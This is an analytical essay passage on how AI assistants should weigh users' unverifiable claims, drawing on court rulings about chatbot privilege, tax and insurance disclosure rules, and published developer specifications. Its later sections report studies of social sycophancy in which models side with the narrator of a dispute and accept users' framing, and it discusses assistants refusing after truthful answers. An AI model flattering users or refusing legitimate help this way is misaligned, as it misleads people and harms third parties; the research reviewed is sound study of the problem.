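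It is hard to say how much candour these rules produce. The comment relies on lawyers' experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given", but that experience doesn't show how much clients would withhold without the protection.

### Are conversations with chatbots protected?

In 2025, a company executive learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out what he might argue, and later shared the results with them. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal court in New York ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

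Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The exchanges also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train on it, and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Nor had the executive consulted Claude to obtain legal advice, as privilege requires. Rakoff found this a closer question, and suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told their client to use it. Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. If the executive had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the protection for that too.

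A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, lets a party refuse to give the other side material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply either, because its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking and no lawyer had asked for these documents. Other courts have been more willing to grant protection. The table draws on the decisions and on two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) and *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

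| Case | Date (2026) | Who used the chatbot | Did the work-product doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner v. Gilbarco (federal court, Michigan) | 10 February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| United States v. Heppner (federal court, New York) | 17 February | Criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No |
| Morgan v. V2X (federal court, Colorado) | 30 March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not to the name of the tool |
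| Tate v. Legacy (state court, Texas) | 3 June | Company with lawyers | Yes, except for some pages |
| Assini v. Hayward (state court, New York) | 4 June | Defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| Fontainebleau v. Boteach (federal court, Florida) | 21 October | Defendant | Only document by document |

In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the defendant's prompts and the replies. The court (Fischer, 2026) cancelled the subpoena, adopting the Colorado court's view that it is "entirely reasonable for a person to expect some privacy" when using AI tools. The courts that protected such material also reasoned that people lose work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to let an opponent get it. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* quotes the Michigan judge's remark that chatbots are "tools, not persons".

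Lee and colleagues call the Heppner ruling the lone outlier. But it is also the only criminal case among the six, and The Texas Lawbook attributes its conflict with the Texas ruling to the wording of the rules. The Texas rule protects a party's own thinking, while Rakoff read the federal doctrine as protecting the lawyer's. All six decisions come from trial courts, so other courts are free to disagree with them.

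The disagreement matters less than it seems for most people who ask an AI assistant for advice, because work-product protection covers only preparation for a lawsuit. Someone who asks about painkillers, or about whether to declare cash income, usually isn't preparing for one. They would have to rely on privilege, which Gunster's *The Burgeoning Framework for AI Privilege and Work Product* describes as "a losing argument" for conversations with AI. Shaw's *United States v. Heppner* (2026) lists the situations Rakoff left open, including tools that aren't public and providers with different privacy policies. Paying for a business service may not be enough to secure privilege, since Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning extends to some of those services.

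A company that wants to keep conversations private may not be able to, either. In December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with a user who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had fought to keep them secret (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Few users will ever be involved in such a case, but it received wide attention, and some people may conclude that anything they type could become public.

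### When asking can harm the user

Answering a question takes time and can annoy the user. The answer can also harm the user if a record of it reaches an opponent or the authorities.

Suppose a user has had a letter from the tax authority about last year's return and asks an assistant how to reply. Asking whether they left out any income on purpose would improve the advice by an average of 3 units per user. But 10% of users would admit that they had, each admission has a 2% chance of reaching the tax authority, and a user loses 2,000 units if it does. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.02 × 2,000, or 4 units per user, so the assistant shouldn't ask. (These numbers are invented, like those for the painkiller question.)

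The assistant can avoid the problem by giving conditional advice: "If you left out income on purpose, speak to a tax lawyer before you reply, and don't describe it here. If it was a mistake, you can usually correct the return." It should also answer truthfully if someone asks whether the conversation is confidential, even if the answer leads them to disclose less.

This reasoning depends on the stakes. A heavy drinker who hides their drinking to avoid a remote legal risk, and then damages their liver, has chosen badly. The legal risk matters most in tax, crime, immigration, and disputes over work or children, where someone may later have a reason to look for the record.

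### When an adviser has to ask

American tax advisers work under Treasury Department rules known as Circular 230. Under section 10.34, an adviser preparing a return "may rely in good faith without verification upon information furnished by the client". But the adviser can't ignore what that information implies, and must make reasonable inquiries if it appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with an important fact or assumption.

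If a self-employed courier claims 30,000 miles of driving for work but reports income from only three months, a tax adviser has to ask about the other nine months but doesn't have to inspect the courier's bank statements. If the courier also gives guitar lessons for cash and nothing in their papers hints at it, the adviser can generally prepare the return without finding out about the lessons.

When a duty depends on whether an account looks incomplete, it matters who is expected to notice the gap. Under the rules for preparers who claim certain tax credits for low-income families, the test is what a well-informed preparer would notice. Preparers must also complete a checklist and record the questions they ask, and they face a penalty for each failure. By the standard of a well-informed professional, the painkiller question is incomplete even though nothing in it looks odd, because any pharmacist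 would notice that it doesn't mention alcohol or other medicines.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 491 (2020), a lawyer doing non-litigation work must inquire further if the facts the lawyer knows establish a "high probability" that a client wants help with a crime or fraud. A lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out may be treated as knowingly helping. If the client won't provide the information, the lawyer will usually have to refuse the work.

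Tax advisers and lawyers have different thresholds for asking questions because they ask for different purposes. A tax adviser who asks about the missing nine months is mainly trying to get the return right, and most clients with gaps in their papers have an innocent explanation. A lawyer who asks under Opinion 491 suspects wrongdoing, and an unfounded suspicion can damage the relationship. Under the opinion, other duties, such as competence, may require a lawyer to ask sooner for the client's own sake.

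An AI assistant can use both thresholds. It needs very little reason to ask about a fact that would make the advice safer. If a user says they take no other medicines but later mentions that their cold tablets make them sleepy, the assistant should ask what is in the tablets. It should have much stronger grounds before asking a question that implies the user plans to hurt somebody or break the law.

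### Opinions that rest on stated assumptions

In large business deals, one side's lawyer often writes a formal opinion letter for the other side, for example to tell a bank that a loan agreement is binding. The lawyer can't check every fact, so the letter lists what they have assumed. A shortened, invented example might read:

"We have examined the loan agreement and a certificate from the company's secretary. We have assumed that all signatures are genuine and that the copies we received match the originals. On that basis, the agreement binds the company."

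The lawyer hasn't watched anyone sign and doesn't claim to have. If the signature turns out to be forged, the bank can see that the conclusion no longer holds. But lawyers may not rely on an assumption they know is false. A lawyer who learns that the company's director was in hospital on the day of the signing can't simply assume that the signature is genuine. Section 10.37 of Circular 230 applies a similar rule to written tax advice, and extends it to assumptions the adviser should know are wrong.

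Lawyers also shouldn't assume what the reader wants to know. An opinion that an agreement is binding, "assuming that the agreement is enforceable", would be worthless to a bank relying on it. An AI assistant can make the same mistake by saying "This dose is safe, assuming you have no condition that makes it unsafe". That is true of every drug, and it doesn't tell a heavy drinker which conditions matter.

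An assistant also can't assume that a user has fewer than three drinks a day if the user wrote earlier that they finish a bottle of wine most nights. Stated assumptions protect the reader less in a chat than in a business deal, because a bank has its own lawyers to read the list of assumptions and investigate anything doubtful, while someone with back pain may not read past the dose.

### Who bears the risk of an unasked question?

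Insurance law used to make the customer almost entirely responsible for disclosing relevant facts. Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, whose principles courts also applied to other kinds of insurance, the customer had to disclose "every material circumstance which is known to the assured", even if the insurer never asked. A circumstance was material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about the price or whether to offer cover.

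The result could be harsh, as it was for Mrs Lambert, who had insured her own and her husband's jewellery. The insurer had not asked about criminal convictions, and when she renewed the policy in 1972 she did not mention that her husband had recently gone to prison for theft. She later claimed £311 for missing jewellery. The insurer refused to pay, and in 1975 the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. One of the judges, MacKenna, regretted the outcome, pointing out that Mrs Lambert was not an underwriter and was unlikely to have thought she had to disclose the conviction.

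She knew the fact but may not have realized it mattered. The insurer knew it mattered and could have asked everyone about it in one line of a form.

The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 replaced consumers' duty to volunteer facts with a duty "to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation to the insurer". If the insurer doesn't ask about convictions, a customer who doesn't mention them has made no misrepresentation, and the insurer bears the loss. Whether a customer took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were, so an insurer can't recover much of the old protection by asking, "Is there anything else we should know?"

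The Act also sets different remedies for different kinds of wrong answer. If a misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse every claim. If it was careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. An insurer that charged £300 but would have charged £400 has to pay three-quarters of a claim, so a customer who claims £8,000 gets £6,000. If the customer took reasonable care and still got the answer wrong, the insurer has to pay in full.

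A customer's silence can still amount to a misrepresentation in one situation, when they fail to respond to an insurer's request to confirm or correct details they gave earlier. Under the Insurance Act 2015, businesses must still volunteer material facts, or at least enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. Parliament evidently expected businesses to know more about their risks than households do.

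The consumer reform rests on the principle that the party who knows which facts matter should have to ask about them. This fits AI advice well in one respect. A model trained on a great deal of medicine will have learned that alcohol can matter to someone taking paracetamol, which many users don't know. If the assistant doesn't ask about alcohol and the user doesn't mention it, the failure is mainly the assistant's, and anyone scoring the advice should count it as an error even though every fact the user gave was true.

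The comparison between insurers and AI assistants fails because different parties bear the loss. An insurer that forgets to ask a question pays for the mistake, which gives it a reason to improve its form. When an assistant forgets to ask about alcohol, the harm is to the user's liver, so the developer has a weaker incentive than an insurer to make sure the question is asked, unless courts or legislators make it pay.

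An insurer can also put 30 questions on a form because the customer wants the policy enough to complete it, whereas a chat user may leave after two. The insurance principle therefore supports asking about the few facts most likely to change the advice, but doesn't justify a full questionnaire before every reply. An assistant shouldn't treat silence as confirmation of old details, even though insurers may sometimes do so.

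### Interviewing a client

Lawyers also need a way to find facts that no form covers. Binder and Price's *Legal Interviewing and Counseling* (1977) recommended that the lawyer first let the client describe the problem and what they want. The client then tells the story in order, from the beginning, with few interruptions. The lawyer considers which legal claims might apply, and asks detailed questions about each one, only after that.

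Hearing the client's own account before asking detailed questions guards against settling on a theory too soon. Someone who says "I want to sue my boss for firing me" may go on to mention a month's unpaid wages, a claim that is easier to win. A lawyer who began with 20 questions about the dismissal might never hear about the wages. But the client doesn't know which facts matter legally, so a free account is bound to leave some out, and the detailed questions have to fill the gaps.

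To bring out damaging facts, lawyers often ask, "What will the other side say?" The client can then repeat an accusation without admitting that it is true. Like the question about the iPod's problems that got the most honest answers, this wording implies that there is something to report. It also gives the client a practical reason to be candid, because the opponent will raise the matter anyway. The iPod experiments didn't test this question, and its reputation comes mainly from lawyers' experience. It also works only when there is an opponent, which a user with back pain doesn't have, although an assistant could ask what their doctor would be worried about.

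Explaining the law before hearing the facts can distort the client's story. In the novel *Anatomy of a Murder* (1958), a lawyer tells a client accused of murder which defences are available before asking for his full account, and the client soon settles on a story that fits one of them. An assistant takes the same risk when it tells a tenant that they can leave without penalty only if they reported the damp in writing, and then asks whether they did.

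### Defence lawyers who avoid the facts

Some criminal defence lawyers prefer not to ask whether the client committed the crime. A lawyer may not present testimony they know to be false, so the more the client admits, the less the lawyer can do at trial. Kenneth Mann's study *Defending White-Collar Crime* (1985) describes lawyers who controlled what they learned from clients for this reason.

In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), a man charged with murder told his lawyer that he had believed the victim had a gun but hadn't seen one. Shortly before the trial, he said that he had seen "something metallic". The lawyer believed this was false and warned that he would tell the court if his client testified to it. The client left it out, and the jury convicted him. The US Supreme Court held that the lawyer had not violated his client's right to effective legal assistance. The lawyer had reason to object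 only because he had heard the first version.

Defenders of this practice add that the prosecution has to prove its case, so the lawyer's main job is to test the evidence. The lawyer can find out what evidence the police have without asking the client for a confession.

Monroe Freedman, a law professor who wrote about the problem from 1966 onwards, thought that lawyers should learn everything and keep it confidential. A lawyer who avoids the facts may be surprised by the prosecution or miss a defence. For example, a client who falsely denies having been in a fight may not know that self-defence could clear them. The American Bar Association's standards for defence lawyers have also warned them not to suggest that a client be less than candid so that the lawyer is freer to act.

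Freedman's argument seems stronger for advice outside a courtroom, where the adviser has no false testimony to present and the adviser's ignorance mostly harms the client. But an AI assistant can accidentally create a similar incentive. If it refuses to help after a truthful answer, users will learn to leave the truth out. The assistant will then appear to have fewer dangerous conversations, but it will know less about the people it advises.

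### Legal intake by AI

Legal aid organisations have begun to test language models for intake, partly because staff spend so much time checking who qualifies. Goodson and Lu (2023) observed in *Intention and Context Elicitation with Large Language Models in the Legal Aid Intake Process* that models tended to give an immediate best guess. They built a demonstration that instead asked clients, in ordinary language, about their circumstances and what they wanted. The demonstration showed that such a system was possible, but they didn't measure whether real clients disclosed more.

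Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, combined fixed eligibility rules with a language model and compared eight models. The best had an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of applicants judged eligible who really are with the share of eligible applicants the system finds. The researchers also wanted few false negatives, since turning away someone who qualifies is usually worse than referring someone ineligible to staff. Both studies used models that are now old. An F1 score for eligibility decisions also doesn't measure how often applicants left out something important, such as a second income or an approaching court date.

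Who runs an intake system may matter as much as the quality of its questions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers owe confidentiality even to people who consult them but never become clients. Rakoff left open the possibility of treating a chatbot as a lawyer's agent when the lawyer directs its use, and Bloomberg Government recommends that businesses set up their legal chatbots this way. A tenant who describes an unpaid debt to a legal aid office's own system may therefore be better protected than one who tells a public chatbot the same thing, although none of the six rulings decided that point. If the protection holds, the office can truthfully tell applicants about it before asking any questions.

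## How far should an assistant believe what users say about themselves?

American tax advisers have official rules on when they may take a client's word. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is a document in which its developer sets out how it should behave. OpenAI published a reorganised version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026.

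OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that a model can check very little of what users tell it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", and Anthropic's constitution says Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to. A user can type "I'm a nurse", "this is for my father" or "I hardly drink" whether or not it is true.

### Two reasons to doubt a claim

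An assistant might doubt what a user says about themselves because the user will get bad advice if it is false, or because other people could get hurt. Misuse is a separate subject. Where a false claim could help someone harm others, developers set some limits that no stated role or purpose can lift.

When only the user is at risk, refusing to believe them does little good. Someone who lies about their drinking to get permission for the full dose of a medicine probably has the tablets already. If the assistant disbelieves them and declines to answer, they still have the tablets but lack the information that might have changed their mind. The assistant doesn't need to decide whether the user is honest if it can give advice that still works when the claim is wrong.

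### What developers ask of their models

Both companies tell their models to give users the benefit of the doubt. One section of OpenAI's Spec has been titled "Assume best intentions". In March 2026, before the reorganisation, it gave the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Anthropic asks Claude to treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public unless there are signs to the contrary, and not to assume bad intent on thin evidence.

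Anthropic also gives an example close to the painkiller question. Claude might allow more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses if it has good evidence that they are a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. That makes sense when the person's profession affects what they will do with the answer. It matters much less when they are the patient, because heavy drinking puts a doctor's liver at the same risk as anyone else's. An assistant may still need to ask about alcohol even if it fully believes the person is a doctor.

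The October 2026 Spec has a new section on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick. The model should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should disclose its assumption or ask. This fits the Spec's value of honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain about. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every reading where it can (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), which for advice means giving a conditional answer.

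OpenAI also warns against overruling people based on a guess. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. Anthropic similarly says that when a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

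An assistant that respects a user's autonomy should still mention alcohol, because a user who has never heard that alcohol matters can't choose to accept the risk to their liver. A user who reads about the risk and takes the full dose anyway has made a choice, however unwise.

The documents differ most in how they try to produce this behaviour. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update has widened the gap. This may make little practical difference for a doubtful claim, since both documents leave the model to judge how much doubt is too much. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples give little guidance on a user who is probably telling the truth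 but would be badly hurt by the advice if they weren't.

Both documents describe what the developer wants. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and that the models people use don't yet fully match it.

### Everyone who might have sent the message

Since Claude can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given setting and choose the way of responding that is best overall. The counts of 1,000 users in the painkiller example follow the same method. An assistant that considers only the person in front of it may fixate on a vivid suspicion. Thinking about everyone else who would type the same words lets it see how many honest people would be worse off if it acted on that suspicion.

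The setting changes who is asking. Suppose someone asks the painkiller question in an app for people recovering from alcohol dependence, where 40% of users have three or more drinks a day. Out of 100 users, 40 drink heavily, and 4 of them deny it even when the question is well worded. The other 60 truthfully say no. A user who says no therefore has a 4 in 64 chance of drinking heavily, or about 6%, which is above the 4.8% tipping point. In a general chatbot, the figure was 1.1%. The assistant should be more cautious in the app, but it has no reason to think worse of anyone who answers there.

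The exercise depends on the model imagining the right people. Anthropic wrote it largely for deciding whether to help with a risky request, where the answer may have to be the same yes or no for everyone. Advice is more flexible, because a conditional answer can serve both heavy drinkers and everyone else.

### Who is responsible for false context?

Anthropic's guidance for Claude has treated a person who gives false context as at least partly responsible for any resulting harm. On this view, a model behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of the information it has, even if that information later turns out to be false.

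This principle seems fair when the user lies deliberately. It is less fair to someone who pours large glasses and sincerely believes he has had two drinks when he has had four. British insurance law also distinguishes between these cases, and requires insurers to pay in full if the customer took reasonable care. Nor does the principle cover a son who says that his father hardly drinks, because the father bears the risk and has told the assistant nothing.

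Responsibility also depends on what the assistant did. If it recommends the full dose without mentioning alcohol, a heavy drinker who follows the advice hasn't given it any false information. If it states the limit and the user ignores it, the user bears much more of the responsibility. But liver damage is just as bad when the user is at fault, so an assistant shouldn't settle for advice that only protects it from blame.

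### When a detailed question still lacks context

An assistant can also trust a user's framing of a decision too much. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes wording for documents like the Spec. The paper suggests that an assistant should often ask clarifying questions before advising, but should give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. It also suggests that the assistant has more reason to challenge the user when the stakes are higher. When the assistant raises a possible bias, it should present it as something anyone in that position might face "rather than as accusation".

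The note presents four scenarios and compares its author's preferred advice with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the chief executive of an AI company is deciding whether to pause development after safety staff report worrying behaviour. The executive says that rivals are rumoured to be close behind and that "Our safety culture is better than theirs, no doubt". The assistant can't verify either claim. The author's preferred reply suggests contacting the rivals to check the rumour. It grants that the claim about safety culture may be true, but calls it self-serving and hard to verify. The models mostly gave long strategic analyses and rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision.

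In another scenario, an executive has to divide computing power among several teams and attaches their plans. The models again gave a detailed analysis, but the author wanted them to ask about the constraints first. The author thought the detail in the attachment may have distracted the models. If so, a long, well-documented request can be as risky as a two-line one, because it looks complete.

This evidence is weak. The author spent a couple of days on the work, wrote the ideal replies and judged the real ones, and calls the conclusions very tentative. Three of the four scenarios also involve people with unusual power. But the result agrees with the tests on health questions, in which models gave specific guidance too soon when a message sounded harmless.

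As a rule of thumb, Forethought suggests that an assistant challenge the way a user sees a decision if the user would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. Even users who don't drink heavily would thank the assistant for asking about alcohol, because the question spares them needless caution.

### What suspicion costs

Most of the people an assistant might suspect are telling the truth. Even after the badly worded question about alcohol, an assistant that treated every "no" as a lie would be wrong 96% of the time.

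It would also offend many of them. In the experiments on question wording, people rated an interviewer as less warm and competent if the interviewer presumed that they had misbehaved, especially in an unusual way. To see how much this could matter, take the earlier follow-up, which asked the 940 users who said no to count last week's drinks. It prevented a total loss of 2,000 and, at 0.6 per user, cost 564. An accusation that cost each user 2 in offence and wasted time would cost 1,880, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. (These costs are invented, and assume that the accusation works as well as the neutral question.)

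Offended users may also be less candid next time. Patients' most common reason for withholding facts was that they didn't want a doctor to judge or lecture them. An assistant that shows distrust is likely to provoke the same reaction, although the surveys didn't ask about distrust as such. If the share of heavy drinkers who deny it rose only slightly, from 40% to just over 45%, a "no" would no longer justify the full dose. The assistant would then be needlessly cautious with honest users because its distrust had encouraged others to lie.

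### Guessing at hidden traits

An assistant that doesn't want to ask may instead guess from a user's name, spelling, job or earlier requests. Some of these guesses have a statistical basis, so it isn't enough to call them all prejudice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 14% of men and 6% of women who ask the painkiller question drink heavily. Should the assistant take the user's sex into account?

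| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heavy drinking before asking | 14% | 6% |
| After a "no" to a badly worded question (40% of heavy drinkers deny it) | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| After a "no" to a well-worded question (10% deny it) | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Before the assistant asks, men and women are both above the 4.8% tipping point, so caution is best for everyone. After a well-worded question, everyone who says no is below it and can have the full dose. Knowing the user's sex changes the advice only when the question is badly worded. In that case, a man who truthfully says no gets needless caution, while a woman who truthfully says no gets the full dose.

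Models may also assume baseless differences between groups. In the experiment with coloured chips, they were far more likely to discard a report from a Black schoolboy than from a white one, although nothing suggested that the Black boy's report was less reliable. Users usually can't tell when this happens.

A correct guess can still intrude on someone's privacy. KIberblick describes an example from OpenAI's Spec in which a user once told the model she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. OpenAI also doesn't want users to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and it expects the model to explain accurately how it used information about them.

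Users sometimes state relevant facts in earlier conversations, so the assistant doesn't always have to guess. If a user wrote in March that they were drinking a bottle of wine a night, the assistant should take that into account when they ask about paracetamol. It can mention what the user said and ask whether it is still true, since habits change. But a user who has often asked for wine recommendations may be buying presents or running a restaurant, so the assistant should just ask them what it asks everyone. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec favours using context silently or naturally where possible. That suits a user's taste in films, but if the assistant suggests a lower dose because of an inference about the user's drinking, it should tell them why so that they can correct it.

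### Letting the stakes decide

An assistant can check a claim without doubting the person who made it, which is the best reply to the worry about false suspicion. How sure it needs to be depends on what would happen if the claim were false. In the painkiller example, the assistant can accept up to a 4.8% chance that the user drinks heavily. For an equally trustworthy user, that limit would rise to 50% if the harm counted as 5 instead of 100, and fall below 1% if it counted as 2,000.

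OpenAI applies this reasoning to AI agents that act on a user's behalf. KIberblick takes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. Most such changes are presumably genuine, but the agent asks because a wrong payment may be hard to recover and a question takes a few seconds. Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task is described as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A model that wrongly believes such a description could do real damage, while wrongly doubting it only leads to unnecessary caution.

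When deciding whether to believe a user, an assistant should weigh the evidence as well as the stakes. If a user says they hardly drink but earlier mentioned drinking two bottles of wine last night, the assistant has a reason to ask again, whatever it thinks of their character. It should ask about the conflict: "You mentioned two bottles last night. Was that unusual?"

When nothing in a user's account suggests a problem, the assistant can ask everyone whose advice depends on the answer the same question, as doctors do in routine screening, so that nobody is singled out. It should ask these standard questions only about the few facts that could lead to serious harm if withheld, and take users at their word about the rest.

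### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user writes: "I'm a nurse, so skip the lecture. My doctor has approved two weeks of paracetamol for my back, and I don't drink much. Can I take the full dose every day?"

A credulous reply would be, "Yes. Since you're a nurse and don't drink much, the full dose is fine." This treats "not much" as fewer than three drinks a day, which the user never said. It also gives their job as a reason, though being a nurse doesn't make the dose safer.

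An accusatory reply would be, "I can't confirm that you're a nurse, and people often understate their drinking. You should stay below the full dose." The first sentence is true, but the reply disputes a claim that doesn't affect the answer, implies that the user is lying, and omits how much alcohol would be too much.

A better reply names the fact the advice depends on: "This depends on alcohol. If you have three or more drinks a day, or take anything else that contains paracetamol, don't take the full dose, and ask a pharmacist what is safe for you. Otherwise, it's fine for the two weeks your doctor approved." The assistant doesn't lecture or comment on the user's job, and the user can compare "not much" with a number.

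Suppose that 1,000 people send this message and 50 of them have three or more drinks a day. Suppose also that everyone follows the cautious advice, that an accusation does 2 units of harm to each user, and that half of the heavy drinkers follow the limit if the reply mentions it.

| Reply | Average loss per user |
|---|---|
| Credulous | 5.0 |
| Accusatory | 6.75 |
| Names the fact | 2.5 |

If users took no offence at the accusatory reply, its average loss would be 4.75, slightly lower than the credulous reply's. The reply that names the fact would have an even lower average loss as long as more than 5% of the heavy drinkers heeded it.

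## What should an assistant do when it hears one side of a dispute?

Users also describe other people, often because they have quarrelled with them. Suppose a user writes: "My sister screamed at me in front of the whole family because I was 20 minutes late for our mum's birthday lunch. Was I wrong?" Everything he says is true, but he leaves out that he had promised to drive their mother there and that she waited for him in the rain.

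He may not be hiding this on purpose. He knows he was late because of traffic, and he mainly remembers the shouting from the lunch, so the lift seems like a detail. His sister would probably mention it first. Anyone describing a quarrel has to leave most of it out and usually wants to look good, so quarrels are the clearest everyday example of people telling only part of a story. The assistant, unlike a judge, will never hear the sister's side. A user who hides heavy drinking mainly endangers himself, but bad advice about a quarrel can also hurt the other person.

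### Do models side with the narrator?

On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, people describe a conflict and other users decide whether they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts where users had blamed the poster and 2,000 where they had cleared the poster. On average, the models approved of the poster's conduct in 42% of the cases users had condemned, and the rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models. When one poster described leaving bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

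The crowd had read the same posts the models were given, so the missing side of the story can't explain this difference. These cases should also have been fairly easy, since the authors looked bad even in their own accounts.

On a separate set of 3,027 personal advice questions, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. An answer accepts the framing if, for example, it gives tips on handling a "difficult coworker" without asking whether the coworker is difficult. These percentages are less reliable because GPT-4o decided which answers counted. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people check this kind of scoring on replies to Reddit posts. Where the two agreed, they judged that 30% of replies accepted the framing, while GPT-4o put it at 52%. But GPT-4o also scored the human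 answers to the 3,027 questions, so the gap between people and models may be more reliable than either percentage.

A model might also disagree with the crowd because it applies different moral standards. To test for this, the latest version of the study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 1,591 conflicts in which the crowd had cleared the writer. GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other party's point of view, and eleven models gave one-word verdicts on both versions. On average, the models told both parties they weren't at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model.

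Klem and Peters repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of these pairs. They tested the models through both the ordinary chat websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use.

| Share of conflicts in which the model cleared both parties | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
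| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models found neither party at fault about twice as often on the website as through the API. Companies may add instructions on the website that make replies warmer, but the study couldn't establish the cause. Most researchers test models through the API, so they would have underestimated how often these three models clear both parties when the public uses them.

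### Effects on the person asking

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because it matches the average of the results for three sets of messages: 48 for everyday advice, 51 for Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster, and 47 for statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

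The researchers then measured the effect on 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that the crowd had condemned, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with approval than with disapproval.

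| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed the two ratings.

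There was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, the researchers also had only the participant's side of the story. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a disapproving model may have pushed them towards an apology they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outside readers had blamed the author.

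People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, were 13% more willing to use the model again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who relies on users' ratings is therefore unlikely to notice the problem, and could make it worse by training models to earn higher ratings.

### Flattery and missing evidence

Even an assistant that never flatters anyone hears only one side of a dispute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exactly one party to each quarrel is at fault and that both are equally likely to ask for advice. The innocent party's account sounds blameless 90% of the time. The guilty party also chooses which facts to include, so their account sounds blameless 70% of the time. A blameless-sounding account then raises the odds that the narrator is innocent only from 1:1 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%.

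An unbiased judge who has to give a one-word verdict will clear a narrator whose account sounds blameless, because that narrator has a 56% chance of being in the right. If both parties consult this judge separately, and how their accounts sound is independent, the judge will clear both of them in 63% of quarrels (0.9 × 0.7). Even without flattery, this rate is higher than the 48% in *ELEPHANT*.

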